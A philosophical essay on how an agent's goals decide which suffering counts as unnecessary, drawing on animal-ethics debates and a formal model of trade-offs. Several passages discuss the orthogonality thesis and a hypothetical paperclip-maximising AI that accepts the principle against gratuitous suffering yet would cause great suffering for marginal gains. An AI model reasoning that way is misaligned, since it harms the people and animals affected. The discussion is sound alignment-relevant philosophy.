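# How an Agent's Other Goals Determine Which Suffering Counts as Gratuitous

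## What it means to call suffering unnecessary

Gratuitous or unnecessary suffering is suffering for which there is no good enough reason. Almost everyone accepts that causing it is wrong, but people agree far less about which suffering qualifies. If a surgeon on a ship with no anaesthetic removes an inflamed appendix from a patient who would otherwise die, most people would call the terrible pain necessary. A surgeon who operated without anaesthetic in a hospital that had it would cause the same pain needlessly. Even when anaesthetic is used, the wound hurts for days afterwards, and most people accept that pain as well. *Vegetarianism* (Rachels, 2012) explains why: suffering is awful, so one needs an excellent reason to cause it, and a surgeon may have such a reason if operating is the only way to save the patient.

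The pain of the knife is the same on the ship as in the hospital, but the cases differ in whether the surgeon had another way to save the patient. Suppose a surgeon cuts open a healthy prisoner to learn how a conscious body reacts to the knife. Anaesthetic would defeat the purpose, so the pain is necessary for it, just as the pain on the ship was necessary for saving a life. Hardly anyone would think this makes it all right. Suffering can be necessary only relative to a purpose, so calling it necessary tells us very little until we know what the purpose is.

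### Ends and means

A *final goal*, or *end*, is something an agent wants for its own sake. A *means* is something the agent does or uses because it serves an end. Suffering has *end-relative necessity* if a given end requires it, whether or not the end is worth pursuing. In principle, one can work out how much suffering an end requires by estimating how much each way the agent could reach it would cause, and taking the smallest figure. Any suffering above that figure is avoidable.

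Suppose that operating without anaesthetic causes 10 units of suffering (the units are invented), 7 during surgery and 3 during recovery. If the goal is to save the patient, and anaesthetic is available, the 3 units during recovery are necessary and the 7 during surgery are not. If the goal is to save the patient without spending anything on drugs, all 10 are necessary. Both calculations are correct. A surgeon who wants to save money and a colleague who objects may agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the pain was necessary, because they have different goals.

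Philosophers have had a similar argument about needs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes. Critics such as Barry, Flew and White think that a claim of need only looks objective, and always refers tacitly to some further end for which the thing is necessary. Defenders answer that "need" has another sense, in which its meaning already fixes the purpose, so nobody has to ask what a starving person needs food for. That may well be right about food, but it helps less with suffering, since people who disagree about a painful experiment on an animal usually disagree about whether the experimenter's purpose is good enough rather than about what the animal needs.

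*Unnecessary Pain, Nutrition, and Vegetarianism* (Weir, 1991) distinguishes two ways pain can be unnecessary. The end may be unnecessary, in which case so is any pain endured in gaining it. Or the pain may be an unnecessary means to a necessary end, because another means is available. A surgeon who experiments on a prisoner causes the first kind of pain, and a surgeon who leaves the anaesthetic in the next room causes the second. Weir writes about eating meat and is mainly concerned with unnecessary means. If people eat meat for nourishment, the question is whether other food would nourish them as well. If they eat it for the taste, nutritional evidence is irrelevant, and the question is whether anyone needs that pleasure.

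Whether a gentler means exists is largely a matter of fact, which even people who do not share the end can settle if they assume it for the sake of argument. To ask whether the end itself is necessary, one can ask what it is for. An operation is for saving a life, and saving the life may be for the sake of the years the patient will enjoy. Eventually the chain reaches something the agent wants for its own sake, and it makes no sense to ask what further purpose requires it. Calling such a final goal unnecessary can only mean that it is not worth having, or not worth the suffering it involves. This is a value judgement, although it is worded like a claim about what depends on what.

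Values also affect which gentler means count as available, because using them usually requires giving something up. *Unnecessary Suffering*, an article on pain in animals, makes the necessity of suffering depend on the seriousness of the purpose, how avoidable the pain is, the costs, and the community's resources. For a patient with appendicitis, anaesthetic in the next room is plainly available, while anaesthetic a day's sail away is available only in a sense, since the appendix may burst before it arrives. Whether such a substitute counts depends on how much of its other goals an agent would give up to prevent the suffering.

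### How far the agreement goes

In *Why You Are Committed to the Immorality of Eating Meat*, Engel says every reader believes that a world with less unnecessary suffering is better than one with more. Engel adds that in most contexts we would think someone without such beliefs morally defective or irrational. *Unnecessary Suffering* argues for the principle on the ground that anyone who denies it must hold that people may do whatever they want with animals, a view few will accept.

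Traditions that agree on little else have something like the principle. Birch (2024) collects examples in *The Edge of Sentience* and uses them to argue that there is an ethical consensus. Kant thought that nobody can wrong a dog, since a dog lacks the rationality that gives people their worth. He still condemned torturing one, because he thought cruelty weakens the torturer's capacity for shared feeling and so breaches a duty the torturer owes to himself. The Talmud contains a long debate about whether the duty to prevent animal suffering comes from scripture or from rabbinic decree, and both sides take the duty for granted. Muhammad, when asked whether kindness to animals earns a reward, said that kindness to any living creature does. Jains and Buddhists teach *ahimsa*, or non-violence, towards all sentient life.

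People who could all endorse the same statement against unnecessary suffering treat animals very differently. The Buddhists of Nepal's Tsum Valley have for over a hundred years prohibited the killing of any animal living there, wild or domestic. Tibetan Buddhists elsewhere typically do kill and eat animals, and often argue that the harsh conditions of the Tibetan plateau make this a practical necessity. Jain ascetics sweep the street in front of them to avoid stepping on insects. Birch acknowledges that for some people no reason may be good enough to justify making an animal suffer, while for others many reasons are, including the pursuit of biomedical knowledge. Courts must also decide which reasons are good enough when they apply animal cruelty laws that prohibit "unnecessary suffering".

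The agreement still has substance. If a farmer who has no wish to hurt pigs could use a method that costs the same and hurts them less, no one would dispute that the extra suffering is unnecessary. People with broadly similar goals would agree that much suffering is unnecessary in this way. It is harder to say how the principle applies to agents whose goals are entirely different.

### Would intelligent agents converge?

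That question matters because some philosophers have hoped that sufficiently thoughtful agents would all come to see suffering as bad. Derek Parfit formulated this hope carefully in his Convergence Claim, which Janaway sets out and criticises in *Attitudes to suffering*. Parfit predicted that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. One of his main examples was the belief that suffering is in itself bad for the sufferer, by which he meant that its intrinsic nature gives us reason not to want it. He thought people had already reached sufficient agreement about this.

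Janaway replies that Nietzsche did not agree that all suffering is bad in itself, and that he based his disagreement on a plausible view of well-being. On this reading, Nietzsche held that people have reason to want suffering they can give meaning to through growth, and have reason not to want suffering only when it remains brute and uninterpreted. If that position is defensible, it is doubtful that everyone would agree that all suffering is bad in itself. Universal agreement that gratuitous suffering is bad looks much more likely, since even Janaway's Nietzsche could probably accept that claim and count growth among the good reasons for suffering. But he could accept it only because "gratuitous" doesn't specify what the good reasons are.

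*Against Coercion* (2026) derives a similar hope about artificial intelligence from moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The paper argues that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align itself with objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

The main obstacle to this line of thought is the *orthogonality thesis*. Nick Bostrom states it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that an agent, however clever or stupid, could in principle want almost anything for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An agent could have superhuman skill at these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.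 Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have room for very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they chose.

The thesis could hold even if moral realism is true. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't have to decide whether it is, because the man may still be an impeccable planner, and "intelligence" here mostly means skill at planning.

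Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* considers the suggestion that a superintelligence would reason its way to good goals because it reasons better than humans in every domain. Dung answers that it might write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to act on them, since changing its goals would normally get it less of what it currently wants. Moral internalism raises a more serious difficulty. In its strong form, it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If moral realism is also true, and a superintelligence would know the moral truths, it seems to follow that it would be motivated to act on them. Realism and internalism are both common views among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism.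 Dung replies that internalism only restricts what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist should conclude that it did not make a sincere moral judgement, but it has still killed everyone.

Orthogonality is easier to dispute as a guide to which minds will actually exist. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that in living organisms knowledge and values evolved together, because both serve survival and growth. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common root. If so, intelligent systems might tend to acquire some moral sensitivity by default. Dung counters that in reinforcement learning, programmers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any score they choose,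 including quite pointless ones. He concedes that it is an open question whether this would still hold for abilities as broad as a superintelligence's.

*Partial moral convergence* is the possibility that intelligent agents agree on some moral principles but not on the rest of their values. Much of this debate instead treats morality as a package that an agent either acquires or lacks. The orthogonality thesis allows for partial convergence, because an agent can have more than one final goal. An agent might want as many paperclips as possible and, among plans that yield equally many, always choose the one with the least suffering. It can sincerely accept that unnecessary suffering is wrong, since it never knowingly causes suffering that it considers unnecessary. It would use the surgeon's anaesthetic if that didn't reduce the number of paperclips, but it would also carry out the experiment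 on the prisoner if the results led to even one more. Accepting the principle has not changed the agent's *alien goals*, which are final goals in which humans would see little or no value.

Someone who shares Parfit's view will object that this agent has not understood what is bad about suffering. If the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it, that reason should weigh against making paperclips, not just break ties. This seems right, and an agent that adopted the principle because it understood what is bad about suffering might well go on to revise its other goals. But that understanding involves more than the principle, and an agent could hold the principle without it.

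People who agree on much more than the principle against gratuitous suffering could still disagree about a great deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to share their values, describes "free parameters" in ethics, which are questions on which people with the same theory can still disagree. Two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would also have to agree on what happiness is and on which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently. Forethought sees little reason to expect people who reflect from different starting points to reach the same answers if there are no objective moral truths. It also cautions against reading much into present agreement. People with quite different values all favour health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose, but they may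 stop agreeing once technology lets each of them pursue exactly what they value. The free parameter in the principle against gratuitous suffering is which reasons are good enough to justify suffering.

### The positions in dispute

Views differ on which reasons can make suffering necessary. On the *waste-only reading*, the agent's own goals decide, and the principle forbids only suffering that the agent could avoid without setting back those goals. Clark (1977), in *The Pretext of "Necessary Suffering"*, complained that people often treat animals this way, judging necessity within activities they never question, so that the principle rules out technical incompetence at most. He insisted that the ends must have some weight. A broader version of his reply is that only worthwhile ends can make suffering necessary, whatever the agent wants. Defenders of proportionality add that even a worthwhile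 end may be too slight to justify the suffering it requires. The most demanding view is that some suffering cannot be justified by other people's purposes, however important.

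## The argument that the principle forbids only waste

A farmer who dislikes hard work could say that some of his animals must suffer if he is to run the farm with as little care as possible. Given that goal, he is right. Stephen Clark uses an excuse of this kind in *The Pretext of "Necessary Suffering"* to show what happens if necessity may be judged relative to any purpose. Even the ban on technical incompetence doesn't rule out the farmer's excuse, because he has made saving effort part of his purpose.

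Clark's requirement that the ends have some weight would rule out torture to impress a friend, or causing enormous suffering to produce a food that satisfies a minor whim. But the phrase "unnecessary suffering" does not include this requirement, so the people applying the principle have to add it, and they may disagree about what to add.

How much suffering agents can call necessary also depends on how narrowly they describe their purpose, because a more exact description leaves fewer alternatives. Clark uses meat as an example. If people only want to eat, they can eat plants. If they want to eat meat, they still needn't make animals suffer, since, he suggests not entirely seriously, they could cook the victims of car accidents. If they insist on meat from slaughtered animals, they could eat less of it and treat the animals better. Factory farming becomes necessary only if people want to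 keep eating as much meat as they do now without attending to the animals' well-being. Clark takes this as a reason for people to change their habits. But all of these descriptions fit the same dinner, and someone who wants to defend the dinner can pick the last one.

Careful philosophers also narrow the purpose in this way, sometimes for good reasons. In *Is Veganism Not Good Enough?*, Jarvis-Campbell (2025) asks whether industrial plant farming harms animals unnecessarily, since harvesters and pesticides kill a great many of them. The harm looks unnecessary if the purpose is to grow enough food for everyone, because farms that kill fewer animals could probably do that if less of the crop went to livestock. But it looks necessary if the purpose is to provide cheap food in the near future. Jarvis-Campbell argues separately that cheap food matters a great deal to poor people, which is a respectable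 reason for choosing that purpose. This separate argument justifies the harm, rather than any fact about what farming requires.

### Fox's charge of circularity

The philosopher Michael Allen Fox once defended experiments on animals. In a 1986 book, he called suffering necessary if researchers had to cause it to get a statistically significant result from an ethically acceptable experiment. He called it unnecessary if it was preventable because the design was thoughtless or faulty, or excessive because the procedure brought no important benefit. He later changed his mind about the experiments. In *On the "Necessary Suffering" of Nonhuman Animals*, Fox (1997) argues that the terms "necessary suffering" and "unnecessary suffering" are meaningless.

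One of his examples is research into how pain works. Anaesthetic would suppress the nervous responses that the researchers want to study, so on the usual view the pain is necessary and they may go ahead. Fox objects that this reasoning is circular. The argument is roughly that doing X is necessary, and X involves using animals that will suffer, so their suffering is necessary.

That inference is not strictly circular, because if X really is necessary and requires the suffering, then the suffering is necessary too. But the inference lacks a reason to think that X is necessary. People can easily overlook this, because "X is necessary" may mean only that the researchers have decided to do X, while "the suffering is necessary" sounds like a justification.

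Fox noticed a related problem that really is circular, though, when he looked back at his old definition. Many people would say that an experiment is ethically acceptable only if it causes no unnecessary suffering. Suppose we make that the whole test, and also say that suffering is necessary when an acceptable experiment requires it. We can then call a well-designed experiment on pain acceptable and its suffering necessary, or call the experiment unacceptable and its suffering unnecessary, and be consistent with both definitions either way. The definitions firmly rule out only a badly designed experiment, which causes suffering that its result doesn't require, whatever we think of its purpose, so they again forbid only incompetence.

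In 1986 Fox avoided this circularity by assuming beforehand that humans may generally use animals for human ends if the benefits are large enough. He left decisions about particular experiments to a review committee. This works only because the assumption already settles the main question. The legal scholar David Bilchitz argues, in reply to Fox and Francione, that the purpose itself must pass a test.

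Fox's argument does not support his conclusion that "necessary" and "unnecessary" have no meaning. He ends by saying that none of the suffering humans cause animals is necessary and that all of it is unnecessary, which he could not say if the words were meaningless. It would be better to call them incomplete, since they have a definite meaning once someone specifies which purposes count. He also objects that in research the animals bear all the harm while others get all the benefits. This objection is about fairness, and it would stand even if everyone agreed on what "necessary" meant.

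### Francione on animals as property

Gary Francione, a law professor who wants to end all human use of animals, argues in *Animals Property & The Law* that people judge necessity so leniently when the victims are animals because animals are property. Under the existing system, which he calls "legal welfarism", owners may treat animals purely as means to human ends, and courts count a use as necessary whenever it belongs to a generally accepted institution, such as farming. Cruelty then means little more than treatment that doesn't serve that use.

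Under this system, a farmer may castrate and brand cattle without pain relief, but may not let them starve because he can't be bothered to feed them. Francione thinks the law draws this line because branding helps the business and starvation destroys the stock, not because starving is worse than branding. In *A Response to Adam Roberts*, he describes such neglect as a waste of animal property, which reduces the wealth of society as a whole.

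In one of his examples, a New Jersey high-school student had used a virus to give live chickens cancer. A local humane society sued the school board under a law against needlessly mutilating or killing animals. Scientists had long known that the virus caused cancer in chickens, and nobody claimed that the experiment had any medical use. The court deferred to experts who thought that using living animals was essential to school biology, partly because it helps students have sympathy for living things, and on this view the experiment was necessary.

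Francione separates causal necessity from moral necessity. A promoter who says that a rodeo needs animals is making a true causal claim, since a rodeo without animals would not be a rodeo. To someone who doesn't care for rodeos, the claim that the animals' suffering is necessary sounds like a moral judgement, and probably a bad one. Francione finds the line hard to draw because people who use animals can nearly always support their moral judgement with a true causal claim. In *Animals as Property* (1996), he makes a similar point about scientists, who often argue that they must be treating their laboratory animals well enough because otherwise the data would be no good.

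If he is right, legal standards of animal welfare should be nearly the same as those a rational owner who knew all the facts would follow without any law. In *Animal welfare and society* (2022), Francione says that they are. American law, for instance, requires slaughterhouses to stun large animals before killing them. A conscious cow hanging by its legs can injure workers and damage the carcass, so stunning pays for itself. The requirement does not cover birds, which make up about 95 per cent of the animals slaughtered for food in the United States. In *Some brief comments on animal rights* (2020), Francione attributes this to economics, since birds are small, cheap and very numerous.

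The law sometimes forbids more than waste. The European Union, for example, banned conventional battery cages for hens after a twelve-year phase-in. Francione replies that the permitted replacement is barely an improvement, and that such rules never depart far from what is efficient. But they do depart from it, so "only waste" is a slight exaggeration even as a description of the law.

It is also doubtful that property is the cause. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing a later book by Francione in The New Republic (*Slaughterhouse Jive*), points out that ownership normally comes with limits. Homeowners probably may not burn down their own houses, and many American states require owners to give their animals food, shelter and medical care. Sunstein seems right that a society could keep animals as property and still protect them much better. This weakens Francione's explanation, but the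 argument about waste does not depend on it. Any agent can take its own goals for granted and ask only what they require, whether or not it owns the creatures that suffer. Property law makes this easier for humans by leaving owners free to choose most of the goals.

### The dispute over the Montreal Declaration

The vagueness of "unnecessary" has also divided people who agree that humans treat animals very badly. In October 2022, academics specialising in moral and political philosophy issued a joint statement, which has almost 550 signatories from some 40 countries, according to the Canadian research group whose members began the project (GRÉEA, *Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*). In its central sentence, they condemn animal exploitation "insofar as it involves unnecessary violence and harm" (Animal Ethics, *The Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*, 2022).

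Francione gives five reasons for refusing several invitations to sign the Declaration in *Why I Did Not Sign the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*, an essay on his website, Abolitionist Approach. One is that the Declaration did not make clear what "unnecessary" meant. He thinks that suffering is necessary only when people have no meaningful choice, as when someone is starving on a desert island. He argues that if a statement does not specify this, people may treat mere inconvenience as necessity. He mentions supporters of the Declaration who have defended eating animal products while travelling, or with people who might find a vegan off-putting. Francione would never call it necessary to eat meat in an airport just because the only other choices were fruit and crisps.

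This argument is a little harsh, because the text also says that all the harms it describes could be avoided, that most people can already be healthy without animal foods, and that society should aim to close slaughterhouses and ban fishing. Anyone who accepted all of that could hardly think the taste of meat was a good enough reason for killing. But "could be avoided" doesn't specify how much trouble people must take to avoid the harms, and Francione is right that people with quite different habits signed the text. A defender of factory farming who thought that little of the harm was unnecessary could accept the sentence beginning with "insofar" on its own.

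Another reader, an ethicist, found the same text too demanding and argues in *Avoiding Anthropomoralism* that supporting a vegan economy may be praiseworthy but should not count as a moral obligation.

An obvious remedy is to say which purposes count. A blog post called *Conflicts of Vital Interest* warns that many people will consider it necessary to hurt animals to make more money. It suggests forbidding whatever is not "vitally necessary", meaning necessary for human survival and health, though it predicts that people will keep bending the rule out of greed. Francione's test of compulsion is similar. Either restriction would make the principle much stronger, but it would lose the near-universal support that the vaguer version has. Francione doubts that even his own test is enough. Many people who would give up meat still think that some animal experiments are necessary to spare humans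 a tremendous burden, and a rule against unnecessary suffering does not forbid anything that people generally accept as necessary.

### A formal version

The argument starts from the premise that suffering can be necessary only relative to some end, and the principle does not specify one. An agent that applies the principle must therefore use its own ends. Suffering then counts as necessary whenever the agent cannot avoid it without getting less of what it wants. So the principle forbids only the suffering that the agent can avoid without giving up anything it wants.

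A formula for this is easy to reconstruct, though Clark, Fox and Francione do not write one. Let V measure how well an option serves all the agent's goals apart from any concern about suffering, and let S be the amount of suffering it involves. On the waste-only reading, an option's suffering is gratuitous if another available option has lower S and V at least as high. The gratuitous amount is the option's S minus the lowest S among all available options with V at least as high.

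Suppose that an agent can make some product in three ways. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Units of product | Units of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| B | 100 | 900,000 |
| C | 99.99 | 0 |

For an agent that wants as much of the product as possible, V is the number of units made. It must reject A, because B yields as much with less suffering. It may choose B, because the only method with less suffering is C, and C yields slightly less. The principle permits C as well, but the agent has no reason to choose it. So the principle prevents 100,000 units of suffering, a tenth of the total. It does not require the agent to give up one ten-thousandth of its output to prevent the other 900,000.

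An agent indifferent to the product, however, assigns the same V to all three methods, so it compares A and B with C and finds that all the suffering in both is gratuitous. The two agents agree about every number in the table and sincerely accept that gratuitous suffering is wrong, but they disagree about whether 900,000 units of suffering are gratuitous because one of them wants an extra hundredth of a unit of product.

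A tiny change in C's yield can change the outcome. If an engineer improved C until it yielded exactly 100 units, B's suffering would become gratuitous, and the first agent would have to switch to the painless method. At 99.9999 units, it could still use B. The rule therefore treats an almost perfect *painless substitute*, a way of reaching the same end without causing suffering, the same as a useless one. Now suppose the agent could prevent any fraction of B's suffering by giving up the same fraction of the hundredth of a unit, such as half the suffering for 0.005 units. The suffering in B would still not be gratuitous, because preventing any of it would require giving up part of the yield.

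On the waste-only reading, the principle only breaks ties between options with the same V. An agent that would give up even a little product to prevent a lot of suffering would behave very differently, but it would be putting some weight on suffering, which this reading does not require.

How much protection this gives therefore depends on how often options tie, and for humans they often do. Most people want only enough of most things and don't notice tiny differences. If a manufacturer needed 99 units to fill an order and had no use for more, A, B and C would be equally good and the manufacturer would have to choose C. A principle that only breaks ties can do quite a lot of good among people like that.

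An agent that can always use more resources will rarely find two plans equally good. The paperclip maker from the previous section can turn any spare steel, energy or time into a few more paperclips, so two plans are equally good only if they use up resources of exactly the same value to it. A gentler plan will usually use up resources worth at least slightly more or slightly less. If they are worth less, the agent would have chosen the gentler plan anyway, and if they are worth more, the principle doesn't require it. Having a limited target might not make equally good plans much more common. An agent that wanted exactly 99 units might still prefer a method that makes 100 on average, in case something went wrong, unless it was also indifferent to very small differences in its chance of success.

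The agent may also have to spend resources looking for the gentler method. Suppose it already knows how to use A, and finding B would take resources that could make 0.001 units of product. Finding and using B would then yield 99.999 units, so A's suffering is no longer gratuitous, and the principle doesn't save even the tenth. This is the lazy farmer's excuse again, except that the trouble is measured in lost product. An agent that is always looking for better methods might still come across B by accident.

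### Does the argument confuse two meanings of "necessary"?

David Sztybel, a philosopher who supports animal rights, thinks that Francione has misused the word "necessary". Sztybel (2007), in *Francione on "Unnecessary Suffering"*, distinguishes three meanings of the word. Something may be necessary because we have no choice about it, because it serves a real need such as health rather than an amusement, or because it is a required means to some end. Water is necessary in the third sense for growing melons, even though nobody has to grow them.

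Francione tries to persuade people to stop using animals by arguing that most people reject unnecessary suffering and most uses of animals involve it, so most people should already reject those uses. Sztybel replies that "unnecessary" changes its meaning between the premises. Defenders of humane farming who say they oppose unnecessary suffering mean suffering that farming does not require, but when Francione says that farming involves unnecessary suffering, he means that nobody needs to farm animals. Both statements can therefore be true without the farmers being inconsistent.

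Sztybel quotes a 1957 Canadian case against the Pacific Meat Company to show that people do use the word in the farmers' sense. Workers had shackled pigs by a hind leg, swung them against a metal wall and cut their throats whether or not they were conscious. The judge reasoned that people must kill hogs before they can eat them, so the fatal injury was a necessity. Sztybel considers this a mistake even in the judge's own terms, because producing pork does not require such rough handling. But he thinks a more careful judge could have used the same sense of the word to defend much of what happens in a slaughterhouse.

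This seems right as a criticism of that argument. Francione had claimed that most of the suffering humans impose on animals is "completely unnecessary however we interpret that notion", but much of it is plainly necessary on at least one interpretation. He knew the word was ambiguous, since in his 1995 book he had already distinguished causal from moral necessity and complained that people who use animals shift from one to the other. Sztybel's objection also doesn't weaken the waste-only argument. If defenders of humane farming use "necessary" in the sense in which melons need water, then opposing unnecessary suffering commits them only to avoiding suffering that their chosen activity does not require. Francione says this is true of the law, and Clark feared it was true of the principle.

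A farmer, a vivisectionist and a paperclip maker can all accept the principle on the reading Sztybel describes, and they would have to change very little to follow it. A principle that forbids all suffering that nobody is compelled to cause is much stricter, and it is not one that almost everyone believes. An argument that relies on both near-universal agreement and the stricter principle needs a further reason why people who accept the weaker principle should also accept the stricter one.

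### What people ordinarily mean

Most people who condemn unnecessary suffering mean more than the waste-only reading allows. Kurt Zouma, a footballer, pleaded guilty to causing his cat unnecessary suffering by kicking and slapping it. Francione observes that nobody thought the problem was that Zouma failed to kick the cat more humanely. On the waste-only reading, he could be criticized only for that failure. Jarvis-Campbell considers someone who says that kicking a cat is necessary to satisfy a craving for kicking cats, and replies that this is not how people use "necessary" in ethics.

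Torturers who enjoy suffering for its own sake are an even clearer problem. They get less of what they want whenever there is less suffering, so every alternative with less suffering has a lower V, and the definition counts none of the pain they inflict as gratuitous. But torture for fun is about the best example of gratuitous suffering there is, so the waste-only reading is wrong as an account of what the phrase means in English.

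One might try to repair the definition by leaving any desire for suffering out of V. That deals with the torturer, but not with Michael Vick, the American football player whom prosecutors charged in 2007 over a dogfighting ring. Dorf on Law's *Animal Rights, Violent Interventions and Affirmative Obligations* (2010) points out that Vick could plausibly have said that he enjoyed the competition and the drama, never the dogs' suffering, and regretted that the dogs had to get hurt. Under the repaired definition, much of the suffering would then be necessary, since a dogfight requires dogs to hurt each other. Few people would accept this as an excuse, because they do not think the drama is worth the suffering.

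So ordinary speakers judge the purpose as well as the means. Jarvis-Campbell includes both in a definition adapted from the philosopher Cheryl Abbate. A harm is morally necessary if some end would be worth the harm and nobody can achieve that end without causing it. Someone might try to exploit this definition by choosing a very grand end. For example, a man who likes kicking cats could say that he is trying to make everyone, himself included, as happy as possible, and that this requires him to kick cats. Jarvis-Campbell answers by asking what the man could achieve without kicking them. He could still make everybody else as happy as possible, so the kicking adds only his own small pleasure, which is not worth the harm.

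The same test works well on the three methods. Compared with C, method B adds a hundredth of a unit of product and 900,000 units of suffering. Given that choice, nearly any human would take C. But the agent that wants the product can make the same comparison and decide that the extra hundredth is worth the added suffering. Jarvis-Campbell counts it as an advantage of the definition that people with different moral theories can interpret "worth the cost" as they wish. A utilitarian can ask whether the end produces the most well-being overall, while a strict deontologist can say that some ends never justify breaking a moral rule. They will all condemn kicking a cat for fun, because they already agree that a moment's fun matters less than the cat's pain. The definition requires this judgement but does not specify how an agent with other values should make it.

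Sunstein's account of "necessary" leads to a similar result. In The New Republic he complains that Francione has not analysed necessity enough, and suggests that people who call something necessary usually mean that it clearly should be done, all things considered. If so, "unnecessary suffering is wrong" means little more than that we shouldn't cause suffering when we shouldn't. This still implies that causing suffering needs a justification, which many acts do not, but it leaves open what would count as one.

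A critic could reply that the agent that chooses B has not accepted the ordinary principle and has only learned to repeat its words. This reply has some merit. If accepting the principle includes accepting roughly the human view of which purposes matter, then the waste-only argument does not apply to anyone who really accepts it. But then we can't infer from an agent's sincere opposition to unnecessary suffering that it accepts the principle. We would first have to know a good deal about its other values.

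Humans don't judge purposes very consistently either. Francione notes that every law student reads about Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a dying companion after nine days without food. The court rejected their defence of necessity. The men had also killed and eaten a turtle earlier in the voyage, but the court never discussed whether that was necessary. Many people who object to fur, or to experiments on dogs, eat meat without asking whether a meal justifies what happened to the animal. They take their own purposes for granted while judging other people's quite strictly. Humans can at least challenge one another about this, because they share enough values for the challenge to have some force. An agent with alien goals could also take its own purposes for granted, but it might share too few human values for anyone to persuade it to question them.

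## The reply that only worthwhile ends can make suffering necessary

A man who kicks a cat for fun may have no other way to get what he wants. People condemn him because what he wants isn't worth a cat's pain. This suggests strengthening the principle so that suffering counts as necessary only if it serves an end worth pursuing. Nobody could then make suffering necessary just by wanting something that required it. Clark asked for something like this when he insisted that ends must have some weight.

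In *When is animal suffering 'necessary'?*, a 2012 article about South African law, Bilchitz turns this idea into a test. A judge should first decide whether the objective matters enough to justify making an animal suffer. If it doesn't, the suffering is unnecessary. If it does, the method must still meet three conditions. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the objective. It must be necessary in the narrower sense that no gentler method would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". The harm must also be proportionate to what the method achieves.

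Bilchitz finds the same reasoning in criminal law and human rights law. A parent who speeds to get a dangerously ill child to hospital can plead necessity, because the child's life matters more than the speed limit. Someone speeding to a football match would have no such defence, even if speeding was the only way to arrive before kick-off.

In one of Bilchitz's examples, hungry elephants wander into a village. They may kill people, so getting them out is an important objective. The villagers could shoot them, hurt them so badly that they never return, dart them and move them elsewhere, or chase them away with a helicopter. Darting and chasing frighten the elephants and carry some risk, but they work, so Bilchitz would usually rule out the two harsher methods. He thinks many supporters of animal rights would agree.

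The words "real and substantial" also guard against purposes described so narrowly that no gentler method will serve them. Bilchitz takes the phrase from the Canadian Supreme Court, which warned judges not to accept an unrealistically exacting account of a government's aim. In the earlier example of three ways to make a product, method B yields 100 units with 900,000 units of suffering, and method C yields 99.99 units with none. The agent that wants the last hundredth of a unit doesn't get to decide what it is worth. If the product is a medicine, the objective passes, but a sensible judge would say that C achieves it and would forbid B. If the product is useless, the objective fails and the judge needn't compare yields.

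### Whether this gives "necessary" a content

Fox concluded that necessary suffering is an empty notion. Bilchitz agrees with Francione that courts often take the purpose for granted, but he thinks they have misapplied the concept. When Francione says that nobody needs to eat meat, he appeals to biological necessity, which concerns what a body requires, not what anyone should do. Bilchitz imagines a person and a goat on a lifeboat with no food. The person may have to kill the goat to survive, but the person's survival isn't metaphysically necessary. Killing the goat becomes *morally* necessary only if the person's survival matters more than the goat's.

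On this account, judging whether suffering is necessary requires judging the purpose it serves. This breaks Fox's circle, because one can assess an experiment's purpose before asking what suffering the experiment requires.

Bilchitz also argues that pleasure and profit are never enough by themselves to justify suffering. If people could justify cruelty by enjoying it, a court could hardly convict anyone. The South African statute also forbids people to set animals on one another or to work an injured animal, even where this would pay, so the legislators can't have thought that money was a sufficient reason. These are good arguments about a statute, but they help less with the bare principle, which has no surrounding clauses to guide its interpretation. The first argument shows that some purposes must fail to justify suffering if the rule is to forbid much, but it doesn't show which ones.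 The second relies on legislators having already decided several cases.

Bilchitz thinks there are very strong arguments that people can live well without meat, but he concedes that judges are highly unlikely to reject purposes that society regards as important, such as eating meat or making scientific progress. He sees some advantage in this, since judges can demand more as attitudes change, and many people who once accepted fur coats and cosmetics tests on animals no longer do. In the meantime, he relies on the means test, which he does not want judges to adjust to public opinion in the same way. He thinks this test would rule out battery cages, and also castration without pain relief, because profit is the only reason for withholding the drugs.

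A farmer could answer that withholding the drugs keeps meat cheap, which society also considers important. Whether the purpose is profit or affordable food depends on who describes it. Even if judges always chose the less flattering description, they would still be applying their own society's view of what matters. In a society of paperclip makers, a fair-minded judge following Bilchitz's procedure would find that making paperclips was an objective of the highest importance.

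### Reasons that hold whatever anyone wants

A moral realist can say that such a society would be wrong, because some things are worth pursuing or avoiding whatever anyone wants. Agony is the most promising example. In his 1979 Tanner Lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel argues that everyone has a reason to want agony to stop, no matter whose it is.

Nagel begins with the view that pain doesn't matter objectively. If that were so, an outside observer couldn't say that a person had a reason not to touch a hot stove, and he invites his audience to try believing this. He then compares two less extreme views. One is that pain has *agent-relative* value, which means that each person has a reason to avoid their own pain, but nobody else needs to care about it. The other is that its badness is *agent-neutral*, so that anyone has a reason to want any pain to stop. Nagel finds the agent-relative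 view odd because it implies that I would have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but there would be no reason for me to have an aspirin.

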